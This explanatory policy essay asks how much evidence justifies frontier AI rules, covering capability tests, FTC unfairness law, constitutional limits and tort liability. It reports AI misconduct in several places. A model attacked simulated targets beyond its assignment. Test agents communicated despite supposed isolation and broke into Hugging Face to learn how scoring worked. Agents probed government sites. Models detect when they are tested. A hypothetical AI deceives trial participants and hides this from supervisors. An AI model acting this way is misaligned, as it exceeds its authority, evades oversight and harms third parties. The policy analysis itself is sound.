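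The comparison supports the principle, but AI research has a weaker basis for prediction than nuclear physics had. Physicists could predict a nuclear explosion because they had measured fission and had a well-tested theory of it. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will be able to do or how it will behave, and the California Report itself describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature.

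Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend rules that generate evidence, such as publication requirements, access for outside testers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They also want lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. A 2025 follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Its authors include Narayanan and the three leaders of the California study.

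The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both would require developers to disclose more and let outsiders check their work. Neither has yet put a number on how much evidence would justify a costly or restrictive rule.

### Capability tests

Evidence about a harm that has not happened comes from capability measurements, precursor incidents, and inference from theory or analogy. Capability measurements are the most systematic, but a capability is only part of a risk. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares a developer's safety framework to a statistical model that uses observable data, such as test scores, to estimate something that can't be observed directly, in this case catastrophic risk. Different testers can get consistent estimates that still measure the wrong thing.

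Kasirzadeh gives several reasons why it might. Two models that are safe alone could be dangerous together, and users may add tools that the testers never tried. The definition of a catastrophe is also somewhat arbitrary. The first version of Anthropic's framework referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold is far lower. The same test result could therefore be strong evidence of a catastrophe under one definition and weak evidence under the other.

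One worrying result came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It runs some of its tests on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without affecting anyone. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software or a service that the real target relies on. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

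The test is evidence about the model's behaviour as well as its ability, because the model exceeded its instructions. But OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so the figure is weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do with the released product. It is better evidence of the danger from stolen weights, or from a developer's own staff running the model without those filters.

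Evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups associated with governments already use AI in cyberattacks, although they are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The California Report, which drew on the previous edition of their review, had listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was growing but unclear.

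Evidence about biological weapons is more mixed. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Such tests have often measured knowledge, and a person who knows how to do something may still lack the practical skill to do it.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked with a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants worked in four-hour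 sessions for eight weeks, with no instruction except safety training and a short course on using AI.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The AI group did no better partly because the models often produced incorrect genetic sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

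This is reassuring, but less so than it appears from the two percentages. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

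Smaller differences favoured the AI group. About 69% of its members kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the fact and estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely.

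The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case, as Hong and colleagues warn. Developers have released several generations of models since mid-2025. An attacker might have more training and better tools than these volunteers, but would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which the volunteers did not have to do. The average effect also matters less for security than for education. If AI enabled one person in a hundred to succeed and did not help the rest, a trial of this size would probably miss it.

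AI appears to help novices more in on-screen tests than in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without it. A regulator who saw only one of these studies might misjudge the danger, overestimating it from the on-screen test or underestimating it from the laboratory trial.

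Together, these results make a good case for requiring capability tests, including some in real laboratories, and for repeating them as models improve. They give weaker support for any particular limit on what a model may do. Tests may also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so tests could miss a dangerous capability before release.

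### The Hugging Face breach

A capability test can show that an accident is possible, while a precursor incident shows that part of it has happened. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction) belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

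The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI believed it had isolated them from each other. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

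This was a loss of control in the broader sense of the term, because the agents acted outside OpenAI's authority and OpenAI did not promptly stop them, since it did not know they were responsible until a week after the attack. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower definition, which also requires that there be no clear way to regain control. They wrote, based on evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The breach does not refute them, because OpenAI did contain the agents, but it makes their conclusion less reassuring.

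A second disclosure makes it harder to treat the breach as a freak accident. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites that summer. Probing a site is less serious than breaking into it, but an agent that probes one without permission has still exceeded its authority.

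The harm at Hugging Face was not physical, and the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* compares the episode to a string of white-collar felonies. METR's findings about the agents' aim do not show whether they would have hurt people to achieve it.

The breach resembles conduct that SB 53 lists, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but its scale falls far short of the law's threshold. A hypothetical example illustrates how much it should change an estimate of mass casualties. Suppose that a disaster requires four things: agents exceed their authority, nobody notices in time, the agents have some means of killing many people, and they use it. If each has a 10% chance given the ones before, the overall chance is 0.01%. The breach provides almost no evidence about the last two steps, but suppose someone raises the first two to 50% because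 of it. The overall chance becomes 0.25%, which is 25 times higher but still only 1 in 400.

It is much better evidence for precautions against loss of control. A developer that wrongly believes its agents are isolated needs better isolation, logs that someone reads, and a quick way to shut the agents down. These precautions have to apply inside the company, because the agents attacked during a test. SB 53 does not ordinarily require a report when a loss of control injures nobody, so the state could miss the precursor incidents it most needs to learn from.

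Congress may have to decide how much evidence justifies an emergency order. The Frontier Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would let the government pause a model that poses a "present or impending catastrophic risk", according to the Los Angeles Times. An official who called a risk "impending" would have to rely on the kinds of evidence described here.

### Inference from theory and analogy

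Where there are no tests or incidents, people argue by analogy with other industries. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, blames competitive pressure for the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. It says engineers had disabled an emergency brake partly because they worried that the car would look overcautious beside its rivals. It gives the same explanation for the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. Bhopal fits less well, because the plant was losing money and cutting costs, not racing to release a product.

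Such cases are good evidence that companies under pressure neglect safety, so they support outside audits. They can't show that an AI model can cause a disaster, because that depends on the model. CFG goes further and wants governments to prohibit some systems before anyone builds them. The reasoning of the evidence dilemma implies that such a burdensome prohibition would need much stronger support than a few analogies.

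Inference is more reliable when it concerns something people understand well, such as the fact that a developer cannot recall stolen model weights. The case for securing weights therefore doesn't require a forecast of how a model will behave, but it does depend on capability tests, because strict security is worthwhile only if the stolen model could do serious harm. There was also a precursor in 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers Meta intended to share them with. No catastrophe followed, but LLaMA was far less capable than the models of 2026.

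## Whether consumer-protection law can reach an injury before it occurs

Most of the evidence about frontier models concerns injuries that might happen. American consumer law already reaches some injuries of that kind, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice that is likely to hurt people, even if it has not yet done so. If this power covers stolen weights or dangerous capabilities, the FTC could require some frontier precautions without a new law from Congress.

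### The unfairness standard

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Since 1994, the FTC has been able to call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018):

- the practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers"
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
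- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

The FTC may cite established public policy as further evidence, but not as its main reason.

These limits go back to a failed attempt to protect children. According to *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), the FTC tried in 1978 to ban all advertising directed at children, calling it immoral and unethical. Congress refused to fund the agency, which closed for several days, and barred it from using unfairness to write rules on children's advertising. In 1980, the FTC issued a policy statement that tied unfairness to consumer injury, and Congress later wrote the statement's three conditions into law. By its own account, the FTC almost entirely avoided using its unfairness power in the 1990s. The last big attempt to stretch consumer law by appealing to children's safety left the FTC with less power over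 every kind of product, so anyone hoping to try again has reason for caution.

### The dispute over "likely" in LabMD

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients for cancer. In about 2005, someone installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer. The program also shared her documents, including a 1,718-page file with the names, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 patients. In 2008, a data-security company called Tiversa found the file, downloaded it and tried to sell LabMD its services. The FTC charged LabMD with unfair security practices in 2013, but the FTC's lawyers never identified a patient who had been harmed.

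D. Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge who first heard the case, dismissed it in November 2015. He took "likely" to mean highly probable, and found that the FTC's lawyers had shown only a possibility of harm. According to the FTC's announcement, he also rejected the theory that LabMD's exposure to a future breach put all its patients at risk, including those whose data had never leaked. An AI developer that secures its model weights poorly but has not yet lost them could make the same defence.

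The commissioners reversed Chappell in July 2016. Ramirez (2016), in *Opinion of the Commission*, wrote that a "significant risk" of injury was enough, and that the FTC should consider both the probability and the size of an injury. A practice could therefore be unfair even if it was unlikely to hurt anyone, provided the possible injury was severe. She added that the FTC should judge the risk as it stood when the company acted. On that view, a developer that took a reckless risk would have acted unfairly even if no harm followed.

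Ramirez relied on two older cases. International Harvester had failed to warn farmers that fuel could spurt from its tractors. The accident rate was below 0.001%, but some victims died or were severely disfigured. Philip Morris had given away sample razor blades in a way that might have let small children get hold of them. No child had yet been injured. The company settled in 1973, so no court reviewed the FTC's reasoning.

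These cases give less support to frontier rules than Ramirez's principle does. A rate of 0.001% among a million tractors would mean ten accidents, so somebody was almost certain to get hurt. An expert witness made a similar point about LabMD. Two to five million people used the file-sharing network at any one time, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a download would lead to many downloads over weeks or months. An AI catastrophe has no known rate to multiply by a large number of users. The danger is a single event that may never happen, and a developer's lawyers could object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that forecasts of its probability have no solid basis.

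LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 2016, the court suspended the FTC's order during the appeal and wrote that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. An update on HealthBlawg (2015), a health-law site, said this cast significant doubt on the FTC's interpretation. But the suspension was a preliminary ruling, and the court's final decision in June 2018 did not settle what "likely" means.

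In that decision, Tjoflat assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair. The court vacated the FTC's order, which required a "reasonably designed" security program, because it didn't specify what the program must contain. If the FTC later accused LabMD of leaving out some measure, each side would call an expert, and a judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them.

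An order to run a "reasonable" program of capability tests would have the same defect. The FTC would do better to name a specific failing, such as letting any employee download a model's weights. Tjoflat suggests that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been easy to enforce. Frontier developers could probably challenge an FTC order in the Eleventh Circuit, because a company may seek review in any circuit where it does business.

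Tjoflat's opinion also requires that an unfair practice violate a policy already established in a statute, the common law or the Constitution. He thought the FTC had implicitly relied on the law of negligence. For frontier models, the agency might now also be able to meet this requirement by citing SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, at least for the duties those laws contain.

### From payment cards to model weights

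The FTC had more success in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that the breaches compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and led to $10.6 million in fraudulent charges (Cooley, 2015). Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices did not cover data security, and that the company had never received fair notice of what the FTC expected.

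In August 2015, the court in FTC v. Wyndham rejected both of Wyndham's arguments. According to National Law Review, the court held that the company had no right to advance notice of the specific security practices it needed. The FTC can therefore sue a company over careless security without first writing a rule on the subject.

The court described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that compares the probability and size of the harm with the cost of better security. It also observed that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured. But that observation did not decide the case, because the alleged fraud had already happened. The court was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the FTC's allegations as true. JD Supra points out that the agency would still have had to prove substantial injury at trial. Wyndham settled that December.

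Model weights, like payment data, are valuable files, and outsiders may suffer if a company guards them badly. A thief can use stolen payment data at once to defraud the cardholders, but stolen weights expose no customer's data, and the thief injures somebody only by using the model for an attack. The FTC would have to show that such an injury was likely.

Consumer-protection law can cover victims who had no dealings with the company, as would usually be the case for people harmed by a developer's model. LabMD mostly dealt with doctors' offices, and some of the patients in its files may not have known that it kept their data. In FTC v. Neovi (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, held a company liable after criminals used its software to draw cheques on the bank accounts of people who were not its customers. If criminals used a poorly guarded model to empty bank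 accounts, the FTC could make a similar argument against its developer. However, Neovi's software had already led to a great deal of fraud.

Consumer-protection law would be harder to apply to a biological attack than to bank fraud. The FTC can treat risks to health and safety as consumer injuries, but a court might doubt that Congress meant to put a consumer agency in charge of preventing terrorism. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic and political significance.

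### Applying the test to the three precautions

For catastrophic risks, the FTC would have little difficulty showing the second element of unfairness, because people cannot reasonably avoid an attack by a stranger with a stolen model or by an AI system that has escaped its operators. The third element depends on what the FTC wants the developer to do. Restricting access to a file is a small burden, but delaying the release of a useful model by six months could deprive its users of large benefits, and the agency would have to weigh that loss. Most of the argument would be about the first element, a likely and substantial injury to consumers.

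Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and the thief then has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The chance of disaster is 0.1% a year, so Chappell would not have called it likely. The expected loss is ten lives a year, which might be enough under Ramirez's reading. But the 1% is a guess, and a guess of 0.01% would reduce the expected loss to one life every ten years.

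The FTC could also base its argument on ordinary crime, since thieves who steal a powerful model and run it without safeguards might well use it for fraud. Better security against fraudsters would also give some protection against terrorists. But fraudsters can already use freely available models, so the FTC would have to show how much more damage they could do with the stolen one and how soon the free models would match it.

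The FTC has already treated a failure to test as part of an unfair practice. In its complaint against LabMD, it faulted the company for not looking for security weaknesses, for example through penetration tests, in which experts try to break into a network. The agency would have a fairly strong case against a company that never tested how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers, because it could point to recent deaths and lawsuits.

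The case would be weaker for weapons capability. To show that releasing an untested model was likely to injure someone, the FTC would need evidence of what the model could do, and the best source of that evidence would have been the test the developer didn't run. Ramirez was also able to compare LabMD's practices with well-known guidance on computer security, but experts agree less about which tests for weapons capability are adequate. SB 53 largely leaves the choice of tests to developers.

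**Loss of control.** A developer that uses a model internally may have sold nothing, but the FTC's power covers practices "in or affecting commerce". An AI agent that breaks into another company's website plainly affects commerce. After the Hugging Face breach, the FTC could cite a real event instead of a hypothetical one. If agents exposed the personal data of a website's users, the injury would resemble the one hackers caused in Wyndham.

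An order to isolate test agents and keep a reliable way to shut them down would therefore be the easiest of the three precautions to defend. The FTC would be responding to an event that had already happened, as legislators do with harm-based rules, but the order might also prevent a much worse one.

The FTC could also write a rule for the whole industry, but Congress allows it to propose an unfairness rule only if it has reason to believe the practice is prevalent. If only one developer failed to isolate its agents, the agency would probably have to proceed against that company alone.

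### The FTC's 2026 investigation

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on September 30, 2026 that the agency had confirmed a much broader investigation of AI developers, opened that summer, into risks to consumers. The investigation's legal basis is the FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

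Two weeks later, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of administrative subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios, citing an unnamed source, said the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and would later send demands to other organisations. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency wanted marketing materials and reportedly planned to seek testimony from top executives.

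The FTC's interest in marketing suggests that it may accuse the companies of deceiving customers about safety, a charge that would not require proof that an injury was likely. Its questions about incidents and safeguards fit an unfairness case better. The agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

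The investigation shows that the FTC is willing to use consumer law to question frontier developers about agents that escaped from tests. It is weaker evidence that the agency will act on an unprecedented danger, because several incidents had already happened when it sent its demands. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also belongs to a White House task force that Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation.

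ABC News notes that FTC investigations can result in civil penalties, but a first unfairness case would ordinarily end in an order. Section 5 penalties apply to companies that violate an order or rule, or that knowingly repeat a practice the FTC has condemned in a contested case. An unfairness order could still change what a developer does before its next release if the order were specific enough to satisfy the Eleventh Circuit.

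### When courts require proof of harm

If the FTC's existing powers are not enough, Congress or a state can pass a new law. The amount of evidence the legislature needs depends largely on whether the law restricts speech.

In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the decision that FIRE cites against chatbot rules, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". California failed this test. It admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and its studies found at most small effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game.

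A law on what chatbots may say to teenagers could face the same test if companies persuade the courts that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to accept that at an early stage of the lawsuit. The suicides that prompted such laws are far more serious than loud noises, but companies dispute that chatbots caused them.

The Court was more lenient in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025). It voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It did not demand the causal proof that California had lacked in Brown.

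That ruling may not help the GUARD Act much. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so the state may check ages. Most conversations with AI companions are not obscene, so a court might treat a ban on minors using them more like the ban on video games and apply strict scrutiny.

To be constitutional, ordinary safety rules on conduct need only a rational basis. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), a cable television case, the Supreme Court said that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". That test would probably apply to duties to secure model weights, isolate agents or measure a model's hacking ability. Lawmakers could constitutionally adopt these duties on less evidence than the capability tests and the Hugging Face breach already provide, though people can still argue that they should wait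 for demonstrated harm.

Banning a model's release because of what it might tell users would affect speech more directly. A ban on publishing weights is harder to classify. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People cannot read ideas in a list of weights the way they can in source code, so a court might treat the weights as part of a machine.

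The Supreme Court has also accepted predictions of harm in some speech cases about national security. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), it upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups certain training and advice, even for peaceful purposes, and accepted that Congress could act to prevent attacks. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court found it reasonable to infer that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so. A narrow limit on what models reveal about biological weapons might survive on similar reasoning.

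### Compelled publication of safety plans

SB 53's central duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. Because publishing the framework is speech, the duty regulates more than conduct, and a court might require more than a rational basis to uphold it.

The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under it, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to an interest such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. But in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court said the harm that such a disclosure addresses must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical". It ruled against California partly because the state had not shown such a harm to justify the notice it required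 from unlicensed pregnancy centres.

Even the lenient test therefore requires some evidence of danger. California could probably provide it for frontier models by citing capability tests and recent incidents, without waiting for a catastrophe. The state would have more difficulty if a court decided that a framework contains opinions on controversial subjects, because strict scrutiny might then apply.

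In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two requirements, holding that they probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies express views about content. In NetChoice v. Bonta, California had required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The requirement in X Corp. v. Bonta was for social-media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

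The NetChoice decision may threaten SB 1119, California's law on risk assessments for companion chatbots, more than it threatens SB 53. An operator that assesses whether its chatbot might encourage self-harm has to judge what the chatbot says to children, while a frontier developer that describes how it protects its model weights is mostly reporting facts. But SB 53 also requires a developer to explain which capabilities would pose a catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this forces it to take sides in a scientific dispute.

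A legislature worried about the First Amendment might require developers to secure their weights and run specified tests rather than publish plans. Those duties would probably cost more to meet but be easier to defend in court.

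## Whether liability after the fact can deter a catastrophe

A legislature could also leave the choice of precautions to developers and make them pay for any damage they cause. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before release, even if no statute requires it to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) suggests that liability may be one of the strongest incentives for preventing harm. If this is true of catastrophes, lawsuits like those families have brought over teenagers' suicides could prevent much of the harm that pre-deployment rules are meant to prevent.

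### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two approaches in an article that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the working-paper version, identifies four factors that determine which works better:

- **Who knows the risk.** If a company understands its product better than the government does, liability has an advantage, because it lets the company choose the precautions.
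- **Whether the injurer can pay.** A company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns.
- **Whether the injurer may escape suit.** Victims may not know who hurt them, or may be unable to prove it.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts need to act only after an injury, while a regulator also has to supervise companies that never hurt anyone.

For frontier AI, the first factor favours liability, since the companies have most of the expertise. The second and third favour regulation if the feared harm is a catastrophe. Administrative cost probably matters least, because there are few frontier developers to supervise.

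A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), sets out the mathematics. Suppose a company spends x dollars on care, and the probability p(x) of an accident that would do h dollars of harm falls as x rises. Society is best off if the company minimises x + p(x) × h. But if the company has y dollars in assets, and the chance that victims sue is q, it will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, a larger harm doesn't make the company any more careful.

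Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator can't see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell therefore finds that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum, and the more dangerous companies exceed it because they could be sued.

Liability adds nothing to the regulator's standard when companies could pay for only a small part of the harm or would probably not be sued. A single standard also does less damage if the companies pose similar risks, which may be true of the handful of American firms at the frontier.

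### A worthwhile precaution that a firm would skip

An example with invented numbers shows how much the limit on assets can matter. A firm worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. It could take a precaution that costs $200 million and halves that chance.

The expected harm to society is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so the precaution saves society $500 million. But the firm can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $50 million, and the precaution saves it only $25 million. A firm that considers only its finances will skip the precaution, even if it is certain that the victims would sue and win.

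Changing what the victims have to prove doesn't solve this. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. In a summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a few developers' laboratories and they cannot get it. That is a good reason for strict liability, but the example already assumes that the victims win, so the firm would still save only $25 million.

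The result depends on the size of the firm. A firm worth more than $400 billion would save more than $200 million, so it would take the precaution. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more than that, and BP survived costs of roughly $65 billion from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But a company's market value isn't cash, and much of it could disappear after a catastrophe. A large company might also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

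Real executives also have reasons for caution that the example leaves out, such as protecting their reputations and not wanting to kill anyone. These reasons may be strong, but they don't come from liability.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that courts award punitive damages when a smaller injury reveals a much larger risk. Courts would add these to compensation for the victim's loss, to collect in advance the damages a company would be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

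He imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

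Weil charges the whole expected loss to one case, which would give the company the right incentive only if such a case was almost certain to arise. If near misses are less likely, the award has to be larger. Suppose the $50 billion firm's model has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that reaches court. The firm could pay for only $50 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe, leaving $950 billion uncovered. Multiplied by the 0.1% chance of catastrophe, that is $950 million in expected harm. To make the firm account for that amount, the award in the near miss would have to be $950 million divided by 10%, or $9.5 billion.

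If the $200 million precaution halves the chances of both the catastrophe and the near miss, it now saves the firm $25 million on the catastrophe and $475 million on the near miss. The $500 million total equals the benefit to society and exceeds the $200 million cost, so the firm takes the precaution.

Liability can deter a firm even if the firm never pays an award, because the expectation of paying changes its behaviour. Liability also doesn't require a government to know which precaution works, which is Gabriel Weil's main reason for preferring it to detailed rules. In an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says he wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait six months for better safety tools. Ordinary negligence law would rarely require that. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk,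 but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

Weil's proposal requires a jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. In the example, a jury that put it at 0.001% instead of 0.1% would award $95 million instead of $9.5 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using such forecasts in policy therefore applies to damages too. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and that a jury would at least know how the system failed. He thinks inaccurate juries would still give developers roughly the right incentive if their errors did not consistently favour one side. That seems plausible for a firm that expects many such cases, but a firm that expects at most one may focus on finding a sympathetic jury.

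### What the Supreme Court allows

State law normally allows punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness. Many dangerous decisions about AI would involve neither. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop this requirement, though state legislatures could.

The Constitution is a bigger obstacle to large punitive awards. Krauss writes in *Punitive Damages and the Supreme Court* that the Court largely ignored punitive damages until single awards became large enough to bankrupt a company. In BMW v. Gore (1996), the Court for the first time struck down a punitive award as a violation of due process. It told courts to consider how bad the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm, and what civil penalties existed for similar conduct.

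In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award against an insurance company that was 145 times the $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensation would satisfy due process. Under a nine-to-one limit, Weil's clinical-trial victims, with $10 million in compensation, could receive $90 million in punitive damages, not $2 billion. For the $50 billion firm, a near miss that did $10 million of harm would cost at most $100 million. Taking the precaution would save the firm about $30 million in total, so the firm would again skip it. A $9.5 billion punitive award would be possible only if the near miss did more than $1 billion of harm.

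The Utah Supreme Court had defended the award with reasoning similar to Weil's. *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* (2003), an article on the case, quotes the court's view that State Farm would be punished "at most in one out of every 50,000 cases".

 

The standard economic reason for multiplying damages is that wrongdoers have a low chance of being punished, as *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* illustrates. The US Supreme Court was not persuaded, because the argument had little to do with the harm to the plaintiffs.

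Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) is an even bigger obstacle for Weil. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Courts may consider harm that could have happened, but only "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". In an AI catastrophe, almost all the victims would be people outside the earlier lawsuit. A jury may still consider the danger to others when it decides how bad the conduct was. The Oregon courts also later upheld the widow's award on other grounds, even though it was nearly 100 times her compensation, so the limit on the ratio isn't absolute.

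Weil thinks a statute might help by giving companies fair notice of the awards they face. But notice would not remove the objection in Philip Morris to punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Existing frontier laws may even make large awards harder to defend, because a developer could point out that California's SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. A legislature might do better to create a large civil fine for near misses, payable to the state. Such a fine wouldn't have to depend on one victim's losses, although the Constitution also limits excessive fines.

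### Whether a near miss would reach court

Even without these limits, Weil's remedy fails if near misses are too rare, because the award needed to deter the firm would be more than the firm can pay. The table continues the example, ignoring the constitutional limits and assuming that the precaution halves both chances.

| Chance of a near miss that reaches court | Award needed | Most the firm could pay | Firm's saving from the $200 million precaution |
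|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $9.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $275 million |
| 0.5% | $190 billion | $50 billion | $150 million |
| 0.1% | $950 billion | $50 billion | $50 million |

The firm stops taking the precaution when the chance of a near miss falls below about 0.7%. Weil acknowledges that his approach works poorly if developers can be confident that no such case will arise. An AI system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its smaller offences.

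A developer might also spend money preventing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. With a fixed award of $9.5 billion, halving only the chance of a near miss would save the firm $475 million and do nothing for society. In the forum discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes this and says the award should depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. By that standard, a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with a suicidal teenager would be a poor case for charging a developer for the risk of a pandemic.

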